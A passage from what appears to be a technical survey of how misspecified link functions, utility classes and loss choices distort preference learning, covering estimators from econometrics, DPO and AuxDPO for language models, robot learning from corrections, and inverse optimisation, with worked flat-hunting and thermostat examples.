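The person takes the first flat 90% of the time in both cases. In the logit model, a probability of 90% corresponds to log-odds of ln 9, so both weights converge to about 2.2. The analyst concludes that ten minutes are worth €100 a month, twice the true value.

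Now the person chooses between two flats, one of which is €100 cheaper but 15 minutes farther from work, so d = (1, −1.5). The cheaper flat's true advantage is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the person takes it 90% of the time. Its fitted advantage is 2.2 − 3.3 = −1.1, so the model predicts they will take it 25% of the time and recommends the other flat.

No test on the original data could have caught the mistake, because the fitted model reproduces both choice probabilities exactly. The true ratio of the weights is 2, but with 10,000 answers the 95% interval would run from about 0.94 to 1.06, and the sandwich covariance would not widen the interval. The fitted weights here measure the person's error rate, which is the same for both features.

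Scores for individual items can go wrong in the same way. Suppose flats A, B, C and D have true utilities of 3, 2.9, 2.8 and 0, and the analyst compares only A with B, B with C, and A with D. The better flat wins 90% of the time in each pair, so the fit gives each pair a gap of 2.2. This puts D 2.2 below A and C 4.4 below A, so C ranks last although it is nearly as good as A. If the analyst compares all six pairs equally often, the order is correct, because the fit then ranks flats by their average win probability and a better flat is at least as likely to beat any given rival.

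### Maximum score and rank correlation

Econometricians have long had estimators that do not assume a link function. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) reviews them and adapts some to language models.

Manski's maximum score estimator (1975) picks the weights that predict the most choices correctly. It assumes only that utility is linear in the features and that, in every comparison, the person is more likely to choose the better option than the worse one. The noise may differ between comparisons, an important advantage because unequal noise badly distorted the trade-offs in Guggisberg's simulations. If the comparisons are varied enough, the estimator recovers the direction of the weights.

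The estimator converges slowly. Its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a logit. This is because the estimator uses only the sign of each predicted utility difference, and small changes in the weights alter that sign only for comparisons near indifference. Horowitz's smoothed version improves the rate to n^(−s/(2s+1)), where s measures how smooth the choice probabilities are, which gives n^(−2/5) for s = 2. Neither version gives choice probabilities or has a convex objective. Both are also hard to extend beyond linear utilities, because every function whose differences have the same signs as the true ones fits equally well.

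Han's maximum rank correlation estimator (1987) assumes that all comparisons share one increasing link, but it doesn't assume the link's shape. Because the link is increasing, the person is more likely to choose the first flat when its advantage is larger. The analyst takes every pair of comparisons in which the person chose the first flat in one and refused it in the other, and finds the weights that most often give the first flat the larger advantage in the comparison where the person chose it.

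This estimator uses differences at every level of utility, not just around zero. Sherman proved that its estimates are asymptotically normal and that their error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as in a logit. It again recovers only the direction of the weights. Unlike maximum score, it is not protected against unequal noise, and its variance is generally larger than the lowest achievable without knowing the link. Klein and Spady's estimator achieves that lowest variance by estimating both the weights and the choice probability as a function of the index.

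### Estimating the link from the data

An analyst who wants choice probabilities as well as weights can estimate the link. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, starts with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, then alternates between finding the non-decreasing curve that best matches the observed win rates and adjusting the scores to suit that curve. In experiments on football, baseball and tennis results, the method could improve both predictions and rankings. The fit to the training data never gets worse between rounds, but the problem is no longer convex, so the search may end at a local optimum. The curve may also have a flat stretch at 50%, where the model predicts a tie between items with different scores.

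When several people label each example, *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) first estimates the direction of the weights, then uses it to fit a non-decreasing link, and then uses that link in the final fit.

*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combines a score for each item with features of each comparison, such as which team plays at home. It leaves the noise distribution unspecified and fixes the scale by setting one feature's weight to 1. If each pair of items is compared a fixed number of times, the estimates of both scores and weights are consistent and asymptotically normal as the number of items grows.

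The guarantee requires noise that is independent of the features, and one continuous feature that ranges widely enough to outweigh the score differences, the other features and the noise. To show why, the paper uses an example in which the feature lies between 2 and 5 or between −5 and −2, and the noise lies between −1 and 1. If one item's score exceeds the other's by less than 1, the feature decides every comparison, so a score difference of 0.9 produces the same results as one of 0.1. If the feature can take any value between −5 and 5, some comparisons are close enough for the score difference to affect the result, and the analyst can recover it.

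### Learning a policy instead of weights

Kallus trains language models without assuming a particular link function. In the usual setup, the ideal policy (the model's probabilities of giving each response) multiplies each original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Every policy therefore implies a reward function, up to scale and a constant for each prompt, and the analyst can search for the policy whose implied rewards best explain the choices under some increasing link. The analyst doesn't need to know the scale because the developer sets a limit on the distance from the original model, which determines how far the final policy moves.

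Additivity restricts which increasing transformations of the reward differences can fit, even though the rewards need not be linear in any features. For three responses to one prompt, the difference between the first and third equals the difference between the first and second plus the difference between the second and third. A transformation m that keeps this property must satisfy m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v), and among increasing functions only multiplication by a constant does. The argument needs at least three possible responses and a rich enough variety of comparisons.

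Kallus offers three methods, which all assume that one link applies to every comparison and that the class of policies contains the optimal one. PSPO finds the best increasing link for each candidate policy. It converges to the optimal policy, but Kallus proves no rate. OSPO estimates the choice probability as a function of the implied reward difference, and under additional smoothness conditions its error shrinks at nearly 1/√n for simple policy classes. RSPO adapts Han's rank correlation and does not estimate a link, but it can converge much more slowly for flexible classes. In one case Kallus works out, OSPO's error shrinks at about n^(−1/4) and RSPO's at only n^(−1/12).

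In simulations with 1,000 comparisons each, Kallus made the true link progressively flatter around zero, so that small reward differences had little effect on the choice. All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As it departed from logistic, direct preference optimisation got worse, PSPO stayed roughly level at a lower standard, and OSPO did best throughout. RSPO also got worse, because its practical version replaces the ranking objective with a smooth logistic approximation that the theorem doesn't cover. In a small experiment with a language model, this version of RSPO was more stable than OSPO and PSPO, which were noisy. A reward model generated the choices, so the experiment tests robustness to the link but not to how people choose.

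*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) handles sequential problems in which an agent's actions change its situation. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction, runs the old and new policies, and asks a judge which set of trajectories is better. If most of N such judgments favour the new policy, the algorithm moves the parameters in that direction, and otherwise it moves them the opposite way. Because it never estimates a reward, it gives an analyst no information about the trade-offs.

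Zhang and Ying assume a smooth, strictly increasing link with a positive slope at zero, and an expected return that varies smoothly with the policy's parameters. They prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary policy, one that no small change improves to first order, which may be only a local optimum. After T steps, with d parameters, episodes of length H and D trajectories in each set, the average slope that remains is at most of order

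√d × [ √(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε ]

up to logarithmic factors, where σ′(0) is the slope of the true link at zero. Halving the middle term takes 16 times as many judgments per step. The quantity ε is the smallest difference in expected return that the judge can reliably detect, and it shrinks at least as fast as H/√D. It appears because a policy can win most comparisons and still be worse on average if its rare failures are costly. Larger sets of trajectories reduce this risk, but people may struggle to judge the average quality of a large set.

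The experiments used two simulated robots and generated choices from either a logistic or a linear link. These are the average returns of the final policies over 50 runs. The evolution strategy keeps whichever policy the judge prefers. ZPG is a similar algorithm, but it assumes a logistic link and uses it to estimate the size of each improvement.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah, logistic / linear | Hopper, logistic / linear |
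|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 / 1,542 | 3,055 / 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 / 1,346 | 3,079 / 2,831 |
| Online direct preference optimisation | 537 / 305 | 1,250 / 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 / 224 | 1,858 / 1,443 |

ZPG does slightly better when its link is right and clearly worse when it is wrong. Zhang and Ying explain that under the linear link, ZPG still moves in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The evolution strategy's results also change, even though it assumes no link, so a wrong assumption doesn't explain every change in the table. Replacing the link also changes how informative the choices are.

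### Asking about the trade-off directly

None of these methods can recover the ratio of 2 from the two questions about rent alone and commute alone. Any pair of positive weights predicts 90% of the choices correctly, the best possible rate, so all pairs have the same maximum score. They also have the same rank correlation, and a freely estimated link can fit the data perfectly with any of them. Kallus's methods need more varied comparisons than these, and Sign-SZPO would need the person to answer new ones. Dropping the logistic assumption avoids a precise but wrong estimate of the ratio, but leaves a very wide range of possible values.

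Asking better questions helps more than using a better estimator. Suppose the analyst adds two questions in which the first flat is €100 cheaper but either 15 or 25 minutes farther from work, and asks all four questions equally often. The person usually accepts the 15 extra minutes and refuses the 25. The logit still assumes the wrong noise distribution, but its weights now converge to about (4.0, 2.1), which implies that ten minutes are worth €53. Maximum score and rank correlation only narrow the value to between €40 and €67. The choices alone can't narrow it further, so the logit's specific figure of €53 depends on its assumed link.

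## A utility class too small to hold the true preferences

Suppose next that the link function is right, but no utility function in the fitted class matches the person's. In the simplest case, the analyst has left out a feature. The weights on the other features then shrink, and if the missing feature is correlated with them, the estimated trade-offs between them change too. A language model trained directly on comparisons has a related problem. The policies it can express limit the rewards it can fit, so training can make its answers worse even with unlimited honest judgments.

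### A missing feature

The flat-hunter has so far cared only about rent and commute. Suppose street noise matters too, and each unit of it lowers utility by 1. If the analyst records only rent and commute, any difference in street noise between two flats becomes part of the random error.

The logistic choice rule assumes that the error in a utility difference has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. If the difference in street noise has variance v and is independent of the other features, the true variance is 3.29 + v. The logit has no parameter for the variance, so the fit shrinks the weights instead, multiplying each by about

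λ = 1/√(1 + v/3.29)

A linear regression would not shrink the weights on the recorded features. Cramer credits Yatchew and Griliches with the first straightforward derivation of the shrinkage, in 1985, although Lee had mentioned it in passing in 1982. Lee also argued that these weights stay the same if the omitted and recorded features are independent among comparisons with the same answer. This condition differs from plain independence, because two independent features that both influence a choice are usually correlated among comparisons with the same answer.

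Cramer tested the formula on the two-feature set-up described earlier, leaving out the second feature, which varied as much as the error. The formula predicts that the remaining weight falls to about 0.7. Over 100 samples, the estimated weight averaged 0.66 when the omitted feature was normally distributed and 0.61 when it took only two values. Cramer attributes the extra shrinkage to the combined error no longer being logistic. Leaving out an independent feature is therefore a case of the wrong noise distribution, and the estimator still recovers the trade-offs between the other features under the conditions in the previous section.

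The average effect of the remaining feature on the choice probability was 0.129 whether or not the model included the other feature, so the shrinkage does little harm to predictions for the same population. But it makes weights from different samples hard to compare, because a group whose choices depend on more unrecorded factors will seem to care less about rent.

A correlated feature does more damage. Suppose that quiet streets cost more, so that each extra €100 of rent comes with 0.25 fewer units of street noise on average. Paying €100 more then lowers utility by 0.5 directly but raises it by 0.25 through the quieter street. The fit credits both effects to rent. If all the differences are normally distributed, and the part of street noise unrelated to rent has a variance of 1, the weights converge to roughly these values:

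| | Rent weight | Commute weight | Implied value of ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences | −0.50 | −0.80 | €160 |
| Street noise omitted, independent of rent | −0.44 | −0.70 | €160 |
| Street noise omitted, lower where rent is high | −0.22 | −0.70 | €320 |

If each extra €100 bought 0.6 units of quiet, the rent weight would even be positive, as if the person enjoyed paying.

The weights in the last row are suitable for predicting choices among similar listings, where a high rent signals a quiet street, but they mislead when rent doesn't signal quiet. Suppose two flats are on equally noisy streets, and one is ten minutes closer to work but costs €250 more. The fitted model prefers the closer flat by about 0.15, but the person prefers the cheaper one by 0.45.

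### The reward implied by a policy

Developers often train a language model on comparisons in two stages. They first fit a reward model r, then adjust the policy π to maximise

E_π[r(y)] − κ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the original policy and κ sets the penalty for moving away from it. (The β in the earlier example of pooled judges corresponds to 1/κ.) If the policy can be any distribution, the solution is π(y) = π₀(y)e^(r(y)/κ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

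r(y) = κ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + κ ln Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from reward differences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore needs no separate reward model. It takes r_θ(y) = κ ln(π_θ(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward, puts this into the Bradley–Terry model, and adjusts the network's parameters θ to maximise the likelihood of the judgments.

This derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible pairs of prompts and responses, so it can express only some of the possible rewards. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what follows. As in any Bradley–Terry fit, the expected loss is a constant plus a weighted sum of KL divergences. With nᵢⱼ comparisons of each pair, DPO therefore minimises

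Σ nᵢⱼ · KL(pᵢⱼ ‖ σ(r_θ(i) − r_θ(j)))

Here, though, the scores must belong to the set implied by policies in the family. DPO projects the true reward onto this set in KL divergence, weighting each pair by its comparison count. If the set contains the true reward, DPO finds it. Otherwise, the resulting policy depends on how often the developer compared each pair.

### Honest judgments, worse answers

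Gopalan and colleagues give an example of how badly this can go. One prompt has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and judges follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1). It starts at θ = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third. Negative values of θ favour the second answer, which has the highest reward, so the family contains good policies.

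Up to a constant, the implied rewards are (κθ, −κθ, 0). Answer 1 should lead answer 3 by 1, which requires κθ = 1. Answer 2 should lead answer 3 by 2, which requires κθ = −2, and it should lead answer 1 by 1, which requires κθ = −0.5. No value fits all three, so the counts determine the compromise. At θ = 0, the slope of the expected log-likelihood with respect to κθ is

2n₁₂(σ(−1) − ½) + n₁₃(σ(1) − ½) − n₂₃(σ(2) − ½) ≈ −0.462n₁₂ + 0.231n₁₃ − 0.381n₂₃

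The log-likelihood is concave in θ, so its peak lies at a positive θ exactly when this slope is positive, which means

n₁₃ > 2n₁₂ + 1.65n₂₃

If the developer compares answers 1 and 3 this often, DPO makes the second-best answer the most likely and the best answer the least likely. The expected reward becomes (2e^θ + 3e^(−θ) + 1)/(e^θ + e^(−θ) + 1). For small θ, training lowers it from 2 to about 2 − θ/3. The policies for κ = 1 are as follows.

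| Training | θ | Probabilities of answers 1, 2 and 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 2.17 |
| DPO, 80% of comparisons between 1 and 3, 10% for each other pair | 0.31 | 44%, 24%, 32% | 1.91 |
| Two stages with an accurate reward model | −1.00 | 9%, 66%, 25% | 2.42 |

In the third row, data is unlimited, optimisation is perfect, and the original policy gives every answer a reasonable probability. DPO still fails because in this family, raising answer 1 above answer 3 means lowering answer 2 by the same amount.

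In two-stage training, a reward model with a free score for each answer recovers the rewards (2, 3, 1), up to a constant, whatever the mix of comparisons. The second stage then scores each policy by its expected reward minus a penalty for changing the original policy, so any policy that scores above the original must have at least as high an expected reward. This guarantee depends on an accurate reward model. If the reward model could only assign scores of the form (x, −x, 0), the skewed comparisons would give x = 0.31, and the second stage would produce the same bad policy as DPO.

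### The AuxDPO repair

Gopalan and colleagues propose a method called AuxDPO, which keeps the single stage but adds free terms to the reward. It exploits the fact that two-stage training is insensitive to some differences between rewards. When κ is large, the policy moves only slightly from its original parameters θ₀, and the best move is approximately

θ − θ₀ ≈ (1/κ) F⁻¹g, where g = Σ_y π₀(y) r(y) ∇ln π₀(y)

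The vector g is the gradient of the expected reward, and F is the Fisher information matrix of the original policy, which measures how quickly its probabilities change with θ. A change δ in the reward that doesn't affect g doesn't affect the resulting policy either. In the example, g = (r₁ − r₂)/3, so adding the same amount to the rewards of answers 1 and 2, or any amount to the reward of answer 3, doesn't change the policy.

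AuxDPO fits r_θ + δ instead of r_θ alone, and allows only values of δ that leave g unchanged. The true reward in the example then fits exactly:

(2, 3, 1) = −0.5 × (1, −1, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1)

The counts no longer matter, and the fit gives κθ = −0.5, which is also the two-stage solution for large κ. This approximation is rough at κ = 1, the value used in the table. There, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5, half the exact two-stage value, but the policy does move towards the best answer.

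In practice, AuxDPO gives each response in the dataset its own auxiliary number. For large models, a penalty replaces the exact constraint. If a network has more trainable parameters than the dataset has responses, typically only δ = 0 satisfies the constraint exactly on the sample. Any benefit then comes from the small violations of the constraint that the penalty allows. The theorem for unlimited data does not cover this case.

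Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult questions with up to ten possible answers each. They trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B either on general preference data or on preferences constructed from part of MMLU-Pro. IPO and DPOP are other variants of DPO. These are the percentages of questions that the trained models answered correctly.

| Method | Trained on general preference data | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
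|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPOP | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

They also measured how often three models gave the better of two responses the higher score. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data, though IPO beat AuxDPO in one. In one case, training a small model on general preference data with DPO reduced its accuracy by 8% relative to its starting point, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

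AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO when only a small part of the network was trainable. This fits the theory, since restricting the network shrinks the set of rewards it can express. But the experiments don't measure how far the true reward lies outside that set, so the gains could have other causes. The reported comparisons also leave out two-stage training, the method AuxDPO is meant to match.

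### Which class is too small

Whether two-stage training beats DPO depends on which model is more restricted. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods under unlimited data and exact optimisation, scoring each policy by its expected true reward minus the penalty for moving away from the original policy.

| | Policy class contains the best policy | Policy class too small |
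|---|---|---|
| Reward class contains the true reward | Both methods find the best policy | Two-stage training is at least as good |
| Reward class too small | DPO is at least as good | Either method can win |

Their example for the top right cell also works in the three-answer family above. Suppose the rewards are (r, r, 0) and the developer compares all pairs equally often. Comparisons of answers 1 and 3 push θ up by the same amount that comparisons of answers 2 and 3 push it down, so DPO leaves the policy uniform, however large r is. Two-stage training with a small penalty moves θ far in one direction or the other, because both directions make answer 3, which has zero reward, less likely. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons as the policy changes, does not always close this gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its objective resemble the true one.

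For the bottom left cell, Shi and colleagues restrict the reward model instead of the policy. A reward model limited to scores of the form (x, −x, 0) fits x = 0, so the scores are all zero and provide no reason to change the policy in the second stage. DPO with an unrestricted policy finds the best policy. Reward models are sometimes much smaller than the policies they train. Shi and colleagues cite Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

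A policy can be misspecified even when a smaller reward model is not, because the policy has more to represent. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To imply the right reward, the policy's probability for each token has to reflect how good the possible continuations are and how likely the original model was to write them. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy. Shi and colleagues suggest this is why developers often get acceptable results from a small reward model but not from a small policy.

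If both classes are too small but can express the same set of rewards, the two methods converge to the same policy. Online DPO can do better than either, because it fits the reward on responses that the current policy is likely to give.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), with another model supplying the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers and used the true reward as the reward model, two-stage training did better. When they trained only the last part of the reward model and left the policy unrestricted, DPO did better. DPO also did better when they restricted both, which they attribute to the reward model being weaker than the policy. The results match the theory, but each condition had only three runs, and the condition that favored two-stage training used a perfect reward model, which no developer has.

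### Detecting a missing objective

An omitted feature shrinks the weights, so unusually small weights may be a sign that one is missing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed this idea for robots that learn from people. Their robot represents a person's objective as a weighted sum of features Φ(x) of a movement x, with lower costs being better, and assumes that

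P(x | θ, β) ∝ e^(−βθ·Φ(x))

β measures how rational the person appears. At β = 0 the movements look random, and a large β means the person nearly always picks a movement with a low cost. Multiplying β and dividing θ by the same number leaves the probability of each movement unchanged, so Bobu and colleagues fix the length of θ at 1. They estimate θ and β together instead of assuming a value for β. If β is low for every possible θ, no objective in the robot's hypothesis space explains what the person did.

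Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's hypothesis space had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and the right objective. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the estimates spread almost evenly over all objectives, with β near its lowest value.

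The method failed when the missing feature was correlated with a known one. When the person was in a different place, some movements that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop. From such a demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. In the same way, the rent weight included the effect of quiet streets.

A low β can also be a false alarm. The robot had a feature for the cup's distance from the table, but when people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The optimal motion was to drop to table height at once and stay there, so individual demonstrations looked noisy. All 12 demonstrations together did identify the right objective.

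In a second study, 12 other people each pushed the moving arm to correct a single aspect of its path. Bobu and colleagues estimated β by comparing the effort of each push with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A person who pushes mostly sideways, for example, is probably not trying to lower the cup. The researchers added and removed features from the robot's hypothesis space so that the same push was explicable in some cases and not in others. The estimated β was significantly higher for explicable pushes (p = 0.0017).

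A robot can respond to a low β by asking for clarification or ignoring the input. It can also learn from each correction in proportion to the probability that its features explain it. This limits the damage from a missing feature, but does not reveal what the feature is. (Inverse optimisation faces the same difficulty when the true objective is not among the candidates.)

Choices alone can't separate the size of the weights from the size of the errors, so a low β may just mean that the person is careless. Repeating questions would help to check this. A careless person often changes their answer when they see the same two flats again, while someone who cares about street noise tends to repeat it, though a repeated answer may also come from memory.

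For comparison data, an analyst can also refit the model to different kinds of question, as in the earlier commute example. In the three-answer example, fitting each pair separately gives κθ = −0.5, 1 and −2, and this disagreement reveals the error. But if the developer had compared only answers 1 and 3, the model would fit perfectly and nothing in the data would reveal the error.

Bobu and colleagues expect misspecification to be harder to detect in more expressive hypothesis spaces, because some hypothesis will explain almost any single input. Only a large and varied set of inputs can show that no one hypothesis explains them all.

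## How the choice of loss defines the best parameters

Most of the estimators so far maximise a likelihood, which requires a model of the noise. Inverse optimisation doesn't need one. The analyst observes someone's decisions, assumes they are all optimal or nearly optimal for some objective, and searches for that objective. This requires choosing a loss, which measures the mismatch between an objective and the decisions. If no candidate objective explains every decision, different losses generally lead to different parameters, so the best-approximating parameters are defined only relative to a particular loss.

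### One thermostat, three ideal temperatures

Suppose a household can set its thermostat to any temperature x between 16 and 24 degrees. The analyst assumes that it minimises a discomfort cost

F_θ(s, x) = s(x − θ)²

where s is the number of people at home and θ is the household's ideal temperature. In truth the ideal depends on who is in. The household always chooses 18 degrees when one person is at home and 22 when three are, and the two situations are equally common. The data contain no noise, but no single θ explains them.

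Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, compare three losses that the analyst could use:

- The distance loss is the squared distance between the observed decision and the nearest decision that is optimal under the candidate objective.
- The suboptimality loss is the candidate cost of the observed decision minus the lowest cost available.
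- The first-order loss measures how far the decision violates the conditions for an optimum. It is the most that the cost could fall by moving to another allowed decision if the cost kept its current slope.

For θ between 18 and 22, the losses are as follows.

| Loss | One person at home (18 degrees) | Three people at home (22 degrees) | θ with the lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | (θ − 18)² | (22 − θ)² | 20 |
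| Suboptimality | (θ − 18)² | 3(22 − θ)² | 21 |
| First-order | 12(θ − 18) | 36(22 − θ) | 22 |

The distance loss gives a degree of error the same weight however many people are at home. The suboptimality loss gives it three times the weight when three people are at home, as the assumed objective does. The first-order loss grows in proportion to the error instead of its square, so its best θ equals the more heavily weighted observation, as in a weighted median. By the convergence theorem for M-estimators, the three estimates converge to these different values, so more data does not make them agree. If the household always chose 20 degrees, all three losses would be zero at θ = 20.

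Averaging is a choice too. An analyst who minimises the larger of the two suboptimality losses, instead of their average, gets θ ≈ 20.5.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove that for a convex, differentiable objective

first-order loss ≥ suboptimality loss ≥ (γ/2) × distance loss

where γ is a lower bound on how sharply the objective curves. Low suboptimality therefore guarantees accurate predictions when the curvature is strong. The inequality doesn't make the losses agree on the best θ, as the thermostat shows, and for linear objectives γ is zero and the guarantee disappears.

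They prefer the suboptimality loss mainly because the analyst can often minimise it efficiently, while minimising the distance loss is computationally hard. To reduce overfitting, their estimator minimises the worst-case loss over all distributions within a given distance of the observed data. They explicitly allow the true objective to lie outside the candidates. If the observations contain no measurement error and the analyst shrinks that distance at a suitable rate as data accumulate, the estimator approaches the minimisers of the loss on new data. This robustness helps in small samples but doesn't change what the estimator converges to, so with average suboptimality as the loss, the thermostat estimate still converges to 21.

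### The objective that explains everything

An objective that is zero everywhere makes every decision optimal, so its suboptimality is zero whatever the person does. Any inconsistency in the person's choices can make this objective the best fit. In the earlier commute example, the person sometimes takes the farther flat, so with equal numbers of both comparisons, the average suboptimality is 0.41θ for a positive weight θ on ten minutes. This is smallest at θ = 0, so the analyst concludes that the person doesn't care about the commute.

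Analysts avoid this by fixing the scale of the weights. One option, from Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, is to set the largest weight to 1 in absolute value, which they note rules out no preferences. But when no objective fits perfectly, the choice of normalisation can still change the estimate, because the suboptimality loss is measured in the units of the candidate objective.

The person who errs 10% of the time values ten minutes at €50. If the analyst fits this person's answers to the four questions described earlier by minimising average suboptimality, with the rent weight fixed at 1, the estimated value of ten minutes is €40. If the commute weight is fixed at 1 instead, the estimate is €67. In both cases the fit makes the free weight as small as the majority answers permit, because smaller weights reduce the measured suboptimality of the person's errors.

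The distance loss doesn't have this problem because it depends only on which decisions are optimal, and rescaling the weights doesn't change that. The analyst still has to exclude the zero objective itself.

### Smoothing the objective

Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, avoid the zero objective by another route. They consider a person who maximises a linear objective h_θ·x, and subtract a penalty λΩ(x) from it, where Ω is a strongly convex function such as the sum of squares. The Fenchel–Young loss is the suboptimality of the observed decision in this penalised problem:

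L(θ; x) = max_y [h_θ·y − λΩ(y)] − [h_θ·x − λΩ(x)]

The penalised problem has a single best decision, which changes smoothly with θ. The gradient of the loss with respect to h_θ is the predicted decision minus the observed one. If h_θ is linear in θ, the loss is convex, so gradient descent can minimise it even in large problems. When h_θ is zero, only the decision with the smallest penalty is optimal, so the zero objective no longer fits every observed decision.

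For choices between two flats, minimising these losses gives familiar estimators. Let the decision be the pair of probabilities that the person takes each flat. If Ω is the negative entropy of those probabilities and λ is 1, the Fenchel–Young loss is the logistic log loss, and in the commute example its estimate converges to the same weight of 0.57. The distance loss counts wrong predictions, so minimising it gives Manski's maximum score estimator.

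The penalty therefore acts as a link function. If Ω is half the sum of the squared probabilities, the fitted probabilities in the commute example are 62% and 86%, compared with 64% and 85% for the logit. An analyst who adopts this loss to avoid modelling the noise still implicitly assumes a noise model. At the minimum, the predicted decisions match the observed ones on average, as they do with the logit. This condition reappears in maximum-entropy IRL.

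### Estimators that miss the true parameter

In the thermostat example the losses disagree because the model is wrong. They can also disagree when the model of the objective is right but the observed decisions are noisy. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, study a person who makes the best decision while the analyst sees it with an added error that has mean zero. They separate two kinds of convergence:

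- An estimator is risk consistent if its expected prediction error approaches the lowest that any candidate objective can achieve. This makes sense even if all the candidates are wrong.
- An estimator is estimation consistent if the parameter converges to its true value. This requires a correct and identified model.

They prove that two earlier estimators are in general neither. The estimator of Keshavarz and colleagues (2011) minimises violations of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard equations for an optimum under constraints. The estimator of Bertsimas and colleagues (2015) minimises the first-order loss. Both score an observation by how suboptimal it looks or how badly it violates a constraint, but the noise changes the decision itself.

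One of their simulations shows what goes wrong. A person minimises (θ + u)x over x between −1 and 1, where u varies uniformly between −1 and 1 and the true θ is 1. The best decision is then always −1. The analyst observes it with normal noise of standard deviation 1, so half the observations lie above −1 and look suboptimal even under the true objective. Lowering θ makes these apparent mistakes cheaper, at the price of sometimes predicting the opposite decision. If the analyst squares each first-order loss and counts negative ones as zero, the expected loss is proportional to

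0.50(1 + θ)³ + 4.99(1 − θ)³

which is lowest at θ ≈ 0.52. The predicted error of 0.48 agrees with the simulation. These are the average errors in θ over 100 repetitions. In the quadratic problem, the person minimises x² − (θ + u)x over x between 0 and 1.

| Estimator | Linear problem, 10 / 1,000 observations | Quadratic problem, 10 / 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Distance loss | 0.262 / 0.001 | 0.458 / 0.006 |
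| KKT violations | 0.869 / 0.817 | 0.507 / 0.024 |
| First-order loss | 0.555 / 0.478 | 0.949 / 0.296 |

Aswani and colleagues explain that the two earlier estimators do worst when the best decision lies at the edge of what is allowed, as it almost always does in a linear problem.

### What the distance loss converges to

Aswani and colleagues' estimator minimises the average distance loss. If the cost is strictly convex, so that every situation has a single best decision, the estimator is risk consistent even if the model is wrong. If the model is also correct and identified, the parameter converges to the truth. For linear costs and a wrong model, they prove a weaker result about predictions that include every decision within a small margin of the optimum. A tiny change in linear weights can move the best decision from one corner of the allowed set to another, so the prediction error may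 not approach its best value even when the parameter does.

They also tested the estimators with a wrong model by fitting the quadratic problem above to a person who minimises 1.5x² − (1 + u)x. As the data grew from 10 to 1,000 observations, the avoidable prediction error fell from 0.022 to 0.0017 with the distance loss and from 0.025 to 0.004 with the first-order loss, but only from 0.017 to 0.013 with KKT violations. No θ can achieve an error below about 0.0024 here, so the figures must contain some simulation noise. Even so, the KKT estimator was clearly the best of the three with 10 observations and the worst with 1,000. In another test with a wrong model, where decisions followed a square-root curve, the KKT estimator's error rose from 0.039 to 0.052 as the data grew.

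Minimising the distance loss gives the better guarantee, but it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large instances in reasonable time. Aswani and colleagues search a grid of parameter values, which is practical for up to about five parameters. For larger problems, they first smooth the decisions by averaging those made in similar situations, then minimise the suboptimality of the smoothed decisions. They prove that this faster algorithm also finds the true parameter if the model is correct. When the model is wrong, the two algorithms converge to different parameters. For the thermostat, the grid search converges to 20 degrees and the faster algorithm to 21.

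The assumption that errors average to zero suits faulty measurements better than human mistakes. A household whose ideal is 25 degrees but whose thermostat goes no higher than 24 can only err downwards. If its settings average 23.5, minimizing the distance loss gives an estimated ideal of 23.5. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues point out that the two kinds of error can look alike in the data. An analyst should filter out measurement noise but try to predict a person's mistakes, since those will recur. For human mistakes, they propose a loss that ignores suboptimality up to a tolerance δ.

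Li and colleagues consider the distance loss when the errors do average to zero, a true parameter exists, and best decisions are unique. They show that its expected value then exceeds the minimum by the average squared distance between the decisions that are best under the fitted parameter and those that are best under the true one. They also show that when this distance is small, it limits how much true value the fitted decisions lose.

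### Right decisions from an undetermined objective

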